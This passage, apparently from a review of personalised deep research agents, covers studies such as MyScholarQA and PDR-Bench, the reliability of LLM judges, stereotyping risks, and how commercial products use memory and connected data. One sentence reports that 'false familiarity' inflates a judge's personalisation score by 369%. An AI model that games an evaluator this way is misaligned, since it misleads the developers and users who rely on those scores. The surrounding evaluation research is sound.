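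### Tailored searching or tailored writing?

If most users need the same evidence, an agent can research the subject once and adapt its advice when it writes. The best management books, for example, are presumably the same for users in Hangzhou and Shenzhen. The parent-child communication pilot by Liu and colleagues supports this view, though it covered only one task and one user. They interrupted the agent during its research, turned off its search tool and made it write immediately. When stopped after only four actions, it wrote plans that scored 0.89 out of 1 for fit with the user, compared with 0.91 when it was allowed to finish.

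But a report can fit the user and still include advice that the agent didn't search for. The car insurance report for Hangzhou mentions the local vehicle tax and suggests that the city's low-risk roads could help earn a discount. Gemini hadn't searched for either. Both may have appeared in the results of other searches, or the model may have reproduced them correctly from its training data. Still, a reader who sees citations elsewhere in a report could easily assume that the local claims have the same support.

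The contrast gives two reports on the management task the same label, although only one of the agents had searched for anything local. DeepSeek searched for speaking clubs in Shenzhen and recommended the local Toastmasters, a club for practising public speaking. Gemini made no searches for its user, but its final advice still favoured the right city.

Each explanation is probably true of different facts. Shared evidence is enough to adjust a weekly timetable, but not to find this year's tax rate or a nearby club.

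Agents do change their searches when a fact is easy to turn into search terms. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put Italian shopping questions to three AI search engines, with and without a short description of the buyer. When the description said the buyer wanted to spend as little as possible, at least one query contained a price word in 86–96% of runs on fashion and beauty, sport and travel, compared with 25–46% without a description. Answers for different buyers also had fewer sources in common than repeated answers for the same buyer. These were quick product searches, and most of the comparison is between having a description and having none. Still, the results suggest that the shared searching in DRaligned isn't common to all agents.

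### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could have an agent write the Nanjing report from the material it had gathered for Hangzhou, and compare the result with a report written from Nanjing's own material. If the two were equally accurate and useful, shared evidence would be enough. If the report based on Hangzhou material made more unsupported local claims or missed good local options, the agent should have searched with the user in mind. Repeating this for budgets, health conditions and family circumstances would show which facts about the user need their own searches. Liu and colleagues planned an experiment that would have altered search results, but did not run it.

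Comparing search requests can't replace such a test, because similar requests don't guarantee similar evidence. One of the three searches in the car insurance pair was worded identically in both runs but returned different results. Small differences can also grow. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started pairs of runs from the same query but ranked the available documents differently. By the fourth round, the two runs had different queries in 63.9% of pairs. They also prove that correcting a report's evidence for biased selection can't reveal how a different way of searching would have changed what the agent read, so finding that out requires an intervention.

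Tracing advice back to its sources would help too, but Liu and colleagues had little success. They split the first drafts from 54 runs into 11,241 pieces and looked for web addresses or exact wording from the pages the agent had retrieved. Only 287 pieces matched. The rest wasn't necessarily invented, because agents paraphrase. It would be easier to require a citation for every claim about the user's circumstances and check each claim the way PDR-Bench checks factual ones.

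### Thirteen items checked by people

There is very little human evidence for DRaligned's labels. The paper's main text gives figures for 312 items in each of two rounds of review, but Liu and colleagues got these figures by scaling up the results from 13 preserved items by a factor of 24. They acknowledge that this makes the sample look larger without adding evidence.

The two main reviewers agreed with each other on 8 of the 13 items. Both agreed with the evaluator on all four items for which it had an accepted label, but those four were all sets of search requests. The other nine included final reports, and the evaluator's provisional readings matched the final human label on seven of them. All 13 items came from two tasks in the exploratory study, which used an earlier evaluator, so nobody appears to have checked the labels behind the 0.83 by hand. Other evaluator models produced results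 in the same general direction, but models can share mistakes.

The runs were also a limited test of deep research. The tasks were in Chinese, every agent used the same search service, and the main study set reasoning to its lowest level, so many runs were short. With more reasoning, agents searched for longer, but their final advice didn't suit the intended user more consistently. Reminding agents partway through to reread the user's information had no clear benefit either.

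Above all, the contrast doesn't measure whether the advice was any good.

### A backpacker who is a man or a woman

One pair of prompts in the main study differs only in the user's sex. A computer science student from Suzhou wants to spend two weeks backpacking in Southeast Asia, and asks for an itinerary with places to stay, costs, local customs and safety advice. The student stays in budget hotels or hostels and likes museums and historical sites. The last sentence is either "Also, I am male" or "Also, I am female". Liu and colleagues don't report how the two itineraries compared, but the pair is a good case for considering how to interpret a difference between them.

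Some differences would be helpful. A woman may want to know which hostels have women's dormitories, and dress rules at religious sites can differ by sex. Others would be hard to defend, such as sending her to shopping centres and him to the rainforest. *Whose Journey Matters?* (2024) found that language models giving travel advice tended to suggest shopping venues to women. This student's prompt already mentions an interest in museums and history, so an agent that replaced them with shopping would wrongly put a guess about women ahead of what the user had told it.

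Differences in safety advice are harder to judge. Extra advice for a woman travelling alone could be useful, but the request asks for safety advice in both versions, so if the man's report has hardly any, it may be the faulty one. The contrast can't separate these cases. If each itinerary leaned towards its own user, the pair would score 1 whether the difference was a dormitory or a shopping trip. If the itineraries were the same, the pair would score 0 or be unreadable, even though the same route might be right for both users.

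A better test would specify in advance which parts of the plan should differ. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) does this for short questions. Each of its benchmarks has 1,000 questions where a model should treat groups differently and 1,000 where it should treat them the same. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports accuracy on the two kinds separately, so a model can't do well by always treating groups differently or always treating them the same. For the backpacker, the test could list dormitories and dress rules as parts that should differ, and the route, the museums and the daily budget as parts that should stay the same.

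Stereotypes can enter even when an agent follows its instructions. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes how stating one trait can shift a model's choices on other traits that the prompt leaves open. An agent told only that the student is a woman might also assume she is more cautious or wants more comfort. This risk seems greater when the agent tailors the report at the writing stage. If it adds a warning about a night bus then, without having looked up that bus's safety, it may be relying only on a general impression of women who travel.

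For example, in a pair of marathon requests that varied the runner's sex, DeepSeek's draft for the male version listed "20-year-old male, strong ability to recover" as his biggest advantage. The evaluator treated this as a restatement of the user's details, so the line had no effect on the label. But a beginner who believes it may train harder than he should.

Leaving sensitive facts out of the prompt would prevent some of this. *DRACULA* names stereotyping as a risk and uses only information tied to its system, such as research papers and stated preferences. That works for computer scientists who want a literature review. A backpacker who leaves her sex out of the prompt avoids the shopping centre recommendations, but she may also miss the women's dormitory unless the agent asks or she thinks to request it.

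## What real users found wrong

In the experiments so far, LLM judges, simulated users or people other than the reader decided whether a research report suited its reader. Balepur and colleagues asked the readers themselves, interviewing 21 researchers while they used the agent MyScholarQA. The researchers disliked about a quarter of what it produced, although it had done well in an earlier test of the usual kind, with stand-in users and an LLM judge. Balepur and colleagues presented the work in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, but the agent ran on models from 2025.

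### From a few papers to a tailored report

A MyScholarQA user starts by choosing papers from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific literature. These can be papers they wrote, wish they had written, or need for a current project. A language model then uses the papers to write the editable profile, with five sentences on each of its five aspects.

When the user asks a question, the agent proposes two kinds of action. A model given both the profile and the question writes the personalised actions, and a model given only the question writes the generic ones. The generic actions are useful when a researcher asks about an unfamiliar field, where their past papers are little guide to what they need. An action can change what the report covers, how it explains things, which ideas it offers for the user's own research, or how the agent interprets the question. Some should save the user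 time, for example by skipping definitions they already know.

The agent then writes the report using a modified version of ScholarQA, a research agent from the Allen Institute. ScholarQA turns the question into one set of search terms, whereas MyScholarQA generates several sets from the question and the approved actions. It also highlights the passages that carry out each action in a different colour. The profile affects the report only through the actions, so a mistake in the profile can do little harm unless the user approves an action based on it.

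### The offline test

For the offline test, Balepur and colleagues used 200 computer science questions from an existing benchmark, half for development and half for the final test. They matched each question with up to three researchers who had published at computer science conferences: one whose papers were closely related to the question, one whose papers were less related and one whose papers had little to do with it. These researchers were real, but they hadn't asked the questions and never saw the reports.

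Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the judge, rated 97.1% of the profile sentences written by Gemini 2.5 Pro as consistent with the papers they cited. When given a profile, it also rated the personalised actions a better match than the generic ones more than 90% of the time. This is weak evidence that a user would want those actions, because a model had written them from the same profile.

The reports also scored well. In the table, coverage is how much of the content needed for a correct answer the report includes, and directness is how closely the report sticks to the question. Citation accuracy is how often citations are correct, and citation recall is how often claims have a citation. OpenAI's agent was slow and expensive, so its scores come from only ten questions.

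| System | Coverage | Citation recall | Citation accuracy | Directness | Actions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyScholarQA | 91.4 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 83.2 |
| ScholarQA | 88.9 | 76.9 | 90.5 | 89.1 | 81.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 89.1 | 56.7 | 79.2 | 90.2 | 93.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 81.0 | 46.3 | 64.3 | 82.9 | 75.0 |
| OpenScholar | 77.2 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 97.4 | 82.5 |
| STORM | 72.0 | 64.7 | 73.3 | 92.2 | 74.4 |

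MyScholarQA beat ScholarQA, the system it builds on, on every measure. ScholarQA received the same actions, pasted in after the question, so this was not a comparison between a tailored report and an untailored one. The result shows that MyScholarQA is slightly better at carrying out a list of actions, perhaps because it searches with more terms. Coverage also has nothing to do with the user. In a separate test, it rose with the number of actions, from 90.1 with four to 94.7 with thirty, while the share of actions followed fell from 85.1% to 77.7%.

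The offline test did show one drawback of tailoring. With GPT-4.1, 84.1% of personalised actions were compatible with the question, compared with 93.5% of generic ones. With DeepSeek V3, the figures were 72.3% and 89.2%. DeepSeek's personalised actions conflicted with the question more often when the researcher's papers were further from its subject. This makes sense, because a specialist in reasoning models who asks about education may not want every answer to relate to reasoning models.

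### Five students, then 21 researchers

Before the offline test, Balepur and colleagues tried an early version on five computer science students. Each brought some papers and two questions they had asked a deep research agent. One student compared some of the personalised actions to "speaking with a colleague who knew my work". But the students approved of roughly 60% of the personalised actions and about the same share of the generic ones.

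All five students preferred MyScholarQA's reports to ordinary, untailored ScholarQA reports on their own questions. But they had chosen what the tailored report should do, and the highlights showed them which report it was. They may have preferred it because of the profile, the control they had over it, or their part in making it.

The 21 researchers in the main study were all computer scientists who already used deep research agents, and 19 used OpenAI's. Balepur and colleagues hired them through the freelancing site Upwork for $30 to $40 an hour. Each brought five papers and three questions and thought aloud during a 90-minute session. They spent about 45 minutes on the profile, 5 on the proposed actions and 15 on the reports, though one participant spent the whole session on the profile. Few people would check a profile this carefully outside a study, so ordinary users would probably leave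 more mistakes in theirs.

The participants made 1,044 judgements, each about one sentence of a profile, one proposed action, or the way a report carried out one action. They were satisfied 73% of the time, but this isn't the share of reports they liked. A report could carry out six actions well and two badly, and a reader might still find it useless if those two were the ones that mattered.

### The nine common complaints

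One member of the team read all the judgements and sorted the complaints into 20 types. A second member checked 60 of them and agreed with 90% of the labels. Nine types were common enough to study further. The percentages below are shares of the complaints about each kind of output, not shares of all outputs. For example, 43.8% of the complaints about actions were that they were too narrow.

Most of the examples are invented. They concern a researcher who works on question answering, a branch of AI, and asks for the best datasets in the field. One of her five papers is about trivia.

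| Output | Complaint | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Wrong terms or details for the user's field | 27.6% | It calls her field "information extraction" |
| Profile | Claims too much from a few papers | 17.9% | It describes her work in general as trivia research |
| Profile | States a convention of the whole field | 12.8% | It notes that she lists her contributions |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast | 12.2% | It says she prefers user studies to benchmarks, but she relies on benchmarks |
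| Action | Too narrow | 43.8% | Search only for trivia datasets |
| Action | Drifts from the question | 23.6% | Add a section on recruiting annotators |
| Report | Too vague to inform | 38.0% | It says that the quality of datasets varies, but not how |
| Report | Wrong presentation | 25.3% | It gives her paragraphs when she wanted a table |
| Report | Ignores part of an action | 22.8% | She approved a comparison of size and cost, and it gives only size |

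The instructions for writing profiles probably caused some of these complaints. The published prompt requires exactly five sentences on each aspect of the researcher, 25 in all, and includes the instruction "the more specific the better". A handful of papers may not contain 25 distinctive facts about anybody, in which case the model has to exaggerate, for instance by turning one trivia paper into a research programme. The prompt also requires an explanation of how the researcher differs from most others in the field, which encourages false contrasts. However, users also complained about mentions of conventions such as listing contributions, which the prompt explicitly forbids.

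The 17.9% is for claims that apply to only some of the user's papers, though Balepur and colleagues sometimes describe the agent as overstating expertise. Complaints about statements that were too strong, such as calling somebody a deep expert, were counted separately and were rarer, at 7.1%. Another 8.3% of complaints about profiles concerned sentences that were true but unimportant to the user. These would be very hard to find without asking the user, because the papers support them.

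Users' complaints about the actions were more concentrated than their other complaints, and nearly half were that the actions were too narrow. The prompt calls for very specific actions when the question is close to the user's own work. This suits a specialist who wants to go deeper, but a trivia researcher who asks about datasets may well want to know what exists outside trivia. MyScholarQA users can reject a narrow action in a few seconds. If an agent hides its search plan, the same action could remove most of the relevant literature from the report, and the user would have no obvious way to tell.

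Some complaints reflect the user's expectations more than the action itself. In 13.5% of complaints about actions, the user didn't trust the agent to carry out the action. One participant avoided complex actions until the agent seemed to have "understood the basics".

Only 10.1% of complaints about reports concerned factual errors or bad citations, whereas 38.0% concerned vagueness. This doesn't show that the reports were accurate, because participants had about 15 minutes to review their reports, which is enough time to notice vague writing but not to check many citations.

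Balepur and colleagues also found a more troubling inference while checking offline profiles. The model had suggested that a researcher might not be a native English speaker because of somewhat awkward phrasing in their papers. None of the interviewed users received an inference like this, but an agent that acted on one might simplify a report for someone who didn't need it.

### Why the offline scores missed the complaints

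The offline judge's instructions explain several of the gaps. They illustrated conflict between an action and a question with an example about question answering datasets. In the example, focusing on summarisation would conflict with the question, but focusing on extractive question answering, in which the answer is a passage copied from a text, would not. A user might still reject the second action as too narrow, because it restricts the search to one kind of question answering.

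The test of profile accuracy had a similar weakness. A sentence passed unless it contradicted the papers it cited, and a paper counted as relevant if it supported any part of the sentence. The claim that the researcher in the example works on trivia doesn't contradict her trivia paper, so it would pass even though it misdescribes her other four papers. A report could likewise get credit for adding a section on metrics even if the section was too vague to use.

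Balepur and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that their offline scores missed all nine problems. The score for actions followed was 83.2%, so the offline test showed that reports ignored some instructions. The check for conflicts would also have caught the worst cases of drifting from the question. The offline scores did not measure whether the user wanted a permissible action, or whether a section that technically followed an instruction was worth reading.

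### Could a judge have predicted the complaints?

Better instructions might have fixed this, so Balepur and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could predict the users' reactions when told what to look for. For each of the nine complaints, they took every output that had received it and added two that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and the other the most similar in style to the disliked output. Four judges received the material the user had seen, a description of the possible problem and six worked examples, then predicted whether the user was satisfied.

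Users had liked two-thirds of the outputs in each set, so a judge that always predicted satisfaction would be right about 67% of the time. None of the four judges beat this by a statistically significant margin on any of the nine complaints. Giving the judges fewer or no worked examples didn't change this, and neither did removing the descriptions of the problems.

The judges did badly, but the test was also hard. The published percentages imply that users complained about ignoring part of an action in only 18 outputs, so the judges had 54 examples for that complaint. With so few examples and a correction for making many comparisons, a judge would have needed to be right more than 80% of the time to beat the baseline by a significant margin. Small samples probably don't fully explain the result, though, because Balepur and colleagues describe the judges in the repeat tests as worse than the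 baseline.

Accuracy can also understate how useful a judge is. Suppose a judge detects 70% of the outputs a user disliked and wrongly flags 35% of those the user liked. It is right (0.70 + 2 × 0.65) ÷ 3 = 67% of the time, no better than always predicting satisfaction. But a developer could use this judge to decide which outputs to examine first, whereas always predicting satisfaction would find no problems. So the test is good evidence against replacing users with these judges, but it doesn't show that the judges' ratings are uninformative.

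The same team had found that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one team member on 82% to 97% of yes-or-no checks in the offline test. But they had revised its instructions wherever agreement was low, and most of the checks could be settled by reading the text, such as whether a sentence contradicted a paper, without predicting what a particular person would like. Liang and colleagues had a similar problem predicting preferences in PDR-Bench, where GPT-5 agreed with the human panel on only 43% of comparisons about which report was better.

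Newer models don't seem to have solved this. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, annotators found 54.6% of tailored chat responses no better than generic ones. All five LLM judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave higher ratings than the annotators did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with the annotators' at only about 0.37. Among the five models, those that mentioned facts about the user more often in their own responses also tended to give higher ratings to responses that did the same.

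However, the annotators' ratings had an average correlation of only about 0.33 with one another, so the best LLM judge predicted their ratings roughly as well as another annotator would have. This weakens the case for hiring strangers instead of using a model. The obvious solution is to ask the users themselves, since even careful annotators often disagree about whether a response suits someone else.

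### How rarely researchers ask users

Balepur and colleagues argue that offline tests are necessary, but that real progress on personalisation also requires real users. They reviewed the 43 papers from ACL's 2025 conference with "personalization" or "personalized" in the title. Of the 31 that introduced a method or an evaluation, only two studied real users who supplied their own input and assessed the results.

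One of the two user studies, in an earlier paper by Balepur and others, had eight users. The other covered Scholar Inbox, a service that recommends scientific papers, and collected satisfaction ratings from 1,233 people. According to the survey's appendix, 18 of the 31 papers used LLM judges, and only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for LLM judges and synthetic data, but the same number of user studies. A search by title will miss some papers, and the survey covered only one conference, but two out of 31 is low enough that a few omissions would hardly matter.

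Most studies of personalised deep research don't mention asking real users what they thought of the reports written for them. Li and colleagues relied on an LLM judge and word overlap, and Yoon and Lee on a simulated user. Liang and colleagues had real volunteers, but didn't report asking them this.

Simulated data also makes the agent's job look easier than it is. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compared facts about users that a model had extracted from real and synthetic conversations. The share of facts that annotators found problems with was about 22 percentage points higher for real conversations. Real people ask for things on behalf of others and write fiction, and a model may record both as facts about them. For example, one model inferred from a request for a made-up cover letter that the user had five years' experience in marketing.

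### Would trained judges do better?

The judges in the interview study were ordinary models following a prompt. Balepur and colleagues suggest that a judge trained on real users' ratings might do better, and several papers from 2026 have tried something similar for other tasks.

*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) tested how well models could choose among candidate texts for a particular user. A small prompted model picked the better of two candidates 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. A model trained to score texts for each user found candidates that were 15.5% better than a random choice. "Better" here meant sharing more words with what the user had actually written, which measures imitation rather than usefulness.

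*From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) used a more direct signal of what people want. Its judge learned from records of whether users played or skipped titles recommended on their home page, and it matched the predictions of a conventional system built for that purpose. Research agents have no signal this convenient, because a user who opens a report and closes it again may have found the answer at once or given up.

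In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, training helped less with judging finished responses. Models trained on the annotators' ratings correlated with those ratings at about 0.3, no better than the best prompted judges. The annotators disagreed so much that no judge could have matched them all. A judge trained on one user's ratings might do better than one trained on the average of three users' ratings.

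Training worked much better for checking profiles. In the same paper, a small classifier trained on human labels to detect unsupported facts about a user caught 93% of them, although about 40% of the facts it flagged were fine. In a trial with 250 facts, having the model correct the flagged ones raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%. The most common fault was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one request for a translation that the user was learning French. MyScholarQA makes a similar mistake when it draws overly broad conclusions from a few papers, so a similar check might remove many of those errors before a user sees them.

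*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, but on an easier task. Its judge agreed with human annotators about which of two responses suited a user better in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Both the judge and the annotators had a rubric listing what that user wanted, and the annotators gave the better responses an average score of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge can evidently apply a user's criteria once somebody has written them down, but MyScholarQA's users mostly revealed theirs through their complaints.

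A judge might also be good enough to compare systems even if it is often wrong about individual users. *Puda* (2026) makes this argument about a system that limits how much personal data an AI assistant receives. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings correlated at 0.45 to 0.53 with the average ratings of eight people and captured the general trend across the different amounts of data. The argument is reasonable when the judge's errors are random, since they tend to cancel out, but some errors aren't random. In tests by Spohn and colleagues, false familiarity raised a model's personalisation score by 369% when the judge had no information about the user. An agent that used false familiarity would rise in the rankings however many reports the judge scored.

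### The control users wanted

The interviews also showed what users would like to change about the agent, which automatic scores can't. Participants liked choosing actions, and one said it let them "do what I cannot express in a perfect way". The agent already gave them more control than most do, but they wanted to add their own actions, emphasise some over others, restrict which papers the agent could use, talk to it over several turns and see what it was learning about them. One wanted to be able to turn the proposed actions off.

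Fewer than half of the people surveyed before the interviews wanted to answer follow-up questions, which OpenAI's and Google's agents ask. They disliked explaining their needs again for every request and preferred an agent that would learn about them once. This is a problem for IntentRL and G-STEER, which depend on users' willingness to answer. Letting users choose from a list of actions may be a good compromise, because they still supply the missing information but don't have to put it into words.

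The highlights helped users find the tailored passages, but when a report had many actions, some users found the number of colours overwhelming. Some also trusted the highlights too much. When an action had no highlighted text, they assumed that the report had no content for it, although the agent may have failed to mark that content.

Participants also wanted the agent to draw on materials from current projects and their earlier questions, as well as papers. What they wanted in the reports depended on their work. Some who programmed a lot wanted code, and some theorists wanted formulas. *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025) likewise concluded from interviews about literature reviews that researchers value text written in their own style and in the tone of their discipline.

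Other studies support giving users some control during the research, though not necessarily giving the agent a profile of the user. In *InterDeepResearch* (2026), 15 frequent users of deep research agents could inspect an agent's work and redirect it. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their satisfaction with the process at 4.33 and with the results at 4.47. However, they compared the system with their favourite agent only from memory, and four of them had experience building such agents.

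*An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research* (Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026) presents SteER, an agent that decides when to interrupt the user by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of pausing at each decision. It also keeps updating its description of the user as it works. Human readers preferred SteER's alignment in more than 85% of comparisons. But this result combines the effect of the description with that of the interruptions, and the readers weren't necessarily the users the reports were written for.

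More control could also make it easier for users to avoid ideas they don't already agree with. Balepur and colleagues mention this risk but didn't test it.

### Satisfaction and benefit

All the interview participants were computer scientists who read English fluently and knew how deep research agents work. They also had papers from which a model could infer a profile. The supply chain manager who wants to run a marathon has none, so an agent would have to learn about him from messier records and would probably make more mistakes in his profile. He would also find it harder to tell that a training plan was too narrow than a researcher would to notice missing literature in her own field.

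The bigger limitation is that the main study had no untailored version for comparison. Users were satisfied with 73% of the output, but they might have been just as satisfied with output from an agent that knew nothing about them. This is a real possibility, because the five students liked generic and personalised actions equally. The interviews are therefore much better evidence about what goes wrong with tailoring than about whether it helps.

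Even if users preferred the tailored version, that would not show that it helped them. One participant thought the process could save time "on the order of days", but nobody measured whether it did. A researcher may enjoy a report that presents her field in familiar terms but learn more from one that makes her read unfamiliar literature. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at predicting what will help them, and recommend following users for longer and recording behaviour, such as how long a task takes and which citations a user opens.

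Some of this information already exists for ScholarQA's users. infoDOCKET's *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) summarises the Allen Institute's study of its usage logs. Queries average 37 words, compared with 5 in ordinary academic search, so users already tell the agent a good deal about what they want. They return to old reports, and experienced users engage more with the citations. Comparing these habits for tailored and untailored reports would be an easy way to look for a benefit from tailoring, though users might also return to a report because it confused them.

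Few other studies have let people judge research on their own problems. In *Interaction as Intelligence* (2025), 13 graduate students each spent up to half an hour on a problem that interested them, using an agent they could steer as it worked. The study tested that interaction rather than how well the agent knew the user. *NanoResearch* (2026) comes closer to testing personalisation because its system carries out research projects and adapts to the researcher over several rounds. Three PhD researchers tried it on their own tasks, and their rating of its overall performance rose from 0.65 in the first round to 0.86 in the third. Their ratings for novelty and writing fell slightly in the last round, but the sample is far too small to show why.

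Larger human studies often combine readers' judgments in ways that hide the differences between them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared reports, with at least three voting on each pair. A majority vote is a sensible way to find the report most people would prefer, but it leaves out minority preferences. If two experts want an overview and the third wants technical detail, only the preference for the overview is recorded, and a system trained on that vote learns to favour overviews even for readers who want detail.

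PDR-Bench's volunteers could provide a better test. Each could read three unlabelled reports on a task from their own life: one written with their persona, one with somebody else's and one with none. They could say which they preferred, then use one to make the decision it was meant to help with. A researcher would need to check a few months later whether the marathon runner had kept to the plan and whether he was injured.

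## What deployed products do with user information

In these studies, researchers gave the agents information about the user as a persona or a stack of papers. When the supply chain manager asks a commercial product for a marathon plan, the information it has about him depends on his subscription, his settings and the apps he has connected. The companies explain fairly well how their research agents can read a user's files and emails, but most don't say whether those agents also use what the ordinary chat assistant remembers about him. These features change almost monthly, so a description from January may already be out of date.

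### Mail, files and questions

As of late November 2026, ChatGPT's deep research can search the public web, uploaded files and connected apps such as Google Drive and SharePoint. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, eligible apps are available automatically once permissions allow, so the user needn't select them for each report. In Gemini, by contrast, Google Search is the default source and the user adds Gmail or Drive by hand, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* as it stood in January 2026. The user can also deselect Google Search so that the agent reads only private material.

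Claude's Research mode searches the web, along with Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs if the user has connected them. But connecting a source doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* advised users whose connected documents were ignored to tell the agent explicitly which source to use.

As of December 2026, Microsoft's Researcher can use the files, emails, meetings and chats that a person has access to at work. Microsoft still advises users who want a report for their performance review to name the project whose impact they want to show.

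Li and colleagues found that access to a user's files is useful, but an agent can have that access without knowing the user. The manager's inbox is probably full of flight confirmations, from which an agent could work out that he travels for work, but it would have to search for them even though his request mentions only running.

An agent can also ask the user for information. OpenAI's agent may ask clarifying questions, and it shows a research plan that the user can edit before the work starts. The user can also redirect the work while it runs. Google's agent shows an editable plan too. Microsoft's may ask follow-up questions, which the user can skip by replying "Go ahead". Anthropic mentions neither questions nor a plan in its instructions for Research.

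An editable plan is a safeguard, and close to what MyScholarQA's users liked. It would work better if it showed where each item came from. If the manager finds "gradual weight loss" in his plan, he can delete it, but he may not know whether the agent took it from his request, an old chat or an email from his doctor.

### Does chat memory reach the report?

The chat assistants have their own memory systems, and most also accept custom instructions, which are standing directions from the user about how to respond.

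ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* doesn't mention deep research as of late October 2026, and the company's instructions for deep research don't mention memory, past chats or custom instructions. When OpenAI brought deep research to ChatGPT Work and Codex in September 2026, it named the web, the user's files and connected apps as sources. OpenAI says deep research follows the same privacy settings as regular conversations, but this concerns how long OpenAI keeps the data and whether it trains on them.

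People start deep research from an ordinary chat box, but the research agent may not have the chat assistant's memory. Microsoft sells Copilot Chat alongside a research agent called Researcher. By February 2026, it described Copilot Chat as remembering details and preferences from earlier conversations, but in March it answered the question of whether Researcher had memory with ["To be released soon"].

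Microsoft planned the general release of memory in Researcher for November 2026, according to its August roadmap entry, *Copilot memory in Researcher* (2026). Its December guide to Researcher doesn't mention memory, so it's unclear whether the feature arrived on time. In March, users also couldn't yet control the length or detail of Researcher's reports, which would be one of the most basic forms of tailoring.

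Google's Personal Intelligence, which Google's *Release Notes* date to January 2026, personalises Gemini's answers using past chats, the user's instructions and, if the user connects them, services such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube. In March 2026, Google listed several features it didn't work with, including live voice chats and image generation. Deep Research wasn't on that list, but Google didn't say that Personal Intelligence worked there either.

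Anthropic is no clearer about whether Research uses memory. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (Anthropic, as of August 2026) describes one memory shared between chat and Cowork, where users hand Claude whole tasks, but doesn't mention Research.

The evidence is closest to definite for Perplexity, though it is second-hand. In *How Perplexity memory works*, Mane checked the company's help centre on 16 October 2026 and cites a December 2025 changelog in which Perplexity says memory works in all its search modes. That should include research reports. Mane writes for Supermemory, which sells memory software, but has no obvious reason to get this wrong.

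| Product | Mail and files in research | Before the research starts | Chat memory in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Connected apps, automatically (Nov 2026) | Possible questions; editable plan (Nov 2026) | Not stated (Oct–Nov 2026) |
| Gemini | Gmail and Drive, if selected (Jan 2026) | Editable plan (Jan 2026) | Not stated (March 2026) |
| Claude | Gmail, Calendar and Docs, if connected (June 2026) | Not stated (June 2026) | Not stated (June–Aug 2026) |
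| Perplexity | Not covered by Mane | Not covered by Mane | Yes, by Mane's account (Oct 2026) |
| Microsoft Researcher | Work files, emails, meetings and chats (Dec 2026) | Possible questions (Dec 2026) | Planned for Nov 2026; launch unconfirmed |

Even when an agent uses memory to write a report, that memory may lack the most important facts. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, and Perplexity tries to limit how much health and financial information its memory keeps. These defaults are reasonable, but they can exclude the manager's weight and sore neck, the facts most important for a training plan. An agent that relies on a product's memory may therefore have much less information about its user than the agents that received a full persona in PDR-Bench.

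### What users can see, edit and switch off

All five companies let users delete remembered information and turn memory off, at least for chat. Claude keeps a list of topics that users can read and edit one by one. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of November 2026, users can also turn memory off for a single chat, but only before the first message. ChatGPT has a memory summary that users can correct, and its temporary chats can be unpersonalised.

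Gemini gained a similar summary in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it sorts details into categories such as work and relationships, and keeps a history of changes. Google's help pages limited the feature to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country, in a browser but not in the mobile app.

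Deleting a fact can take several steps. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it, and the "Don't mention this again" option leaves the original source in place. Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and also disconnect the app that holds the information. Microsoft handles saved memories separately from inferences drawn from chat history. If the manager takes a desk job, he may have to remove his old travel schedule from two or three places before he stops getting hotel workouts.

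These controls cover what the assistant remembers, but to understand how a memory affects a particular report, the user needs to know which memories the agent used. Perplexity says its answers always cite the memories and past searches they draw on. ChatGPT may list them under a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the response.

A label of this kind still can't show what the memory changed. For example, if the agent used a trivia researcher's past chats and searched too narrowly because of them, she couldn't tell from the label which papers it had missed.

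### Company claims and independent evidence

As of June 2026, Google promises that Gemini Deep Research will turn a prompt into a "personalized multi-point research plan". Google doesn't explain what makes the plan personal beyond the prompt and any private sources the user adds. In a roadmap entry, Microsoft promises that memory will personalise Researcher's output and reduce repetitive setup. Neither company gives a measurement to support its claim.

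No independent audit seems to have tested whether turning on memory changes a research report in any of these products, and there seem to be no public figures on how many people use memory with deep research. Keverenge's check was independent, but it covered who could open a settings page.

In PDR-Bench, adding a persona to the prompt raised the personalisation scores (P-scores) of 2025 agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. This is the nearest evidence on how deployed products use user information, but it doesn't show that today's products pass that information from memory to the research agent.

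### What the searches give away

Memory can also change an assistant's search queries. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT may use remembered details to improve a query, such as location or dietary preferences when looking for a restaurant. The search service then receives those details. People also reveal details when they search for themselves, but they choose the words. A research agent may write dozens of queries that the user never sees, using facts the user mentioned months ago for another purpose.

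In the shopping study by Monaco and colleagues, AI search engines used price words in their queries far more often when they had information that a buyer wanted to spend as little as possible. Anybody who could read those queries would have learned something about the buyer's finances.

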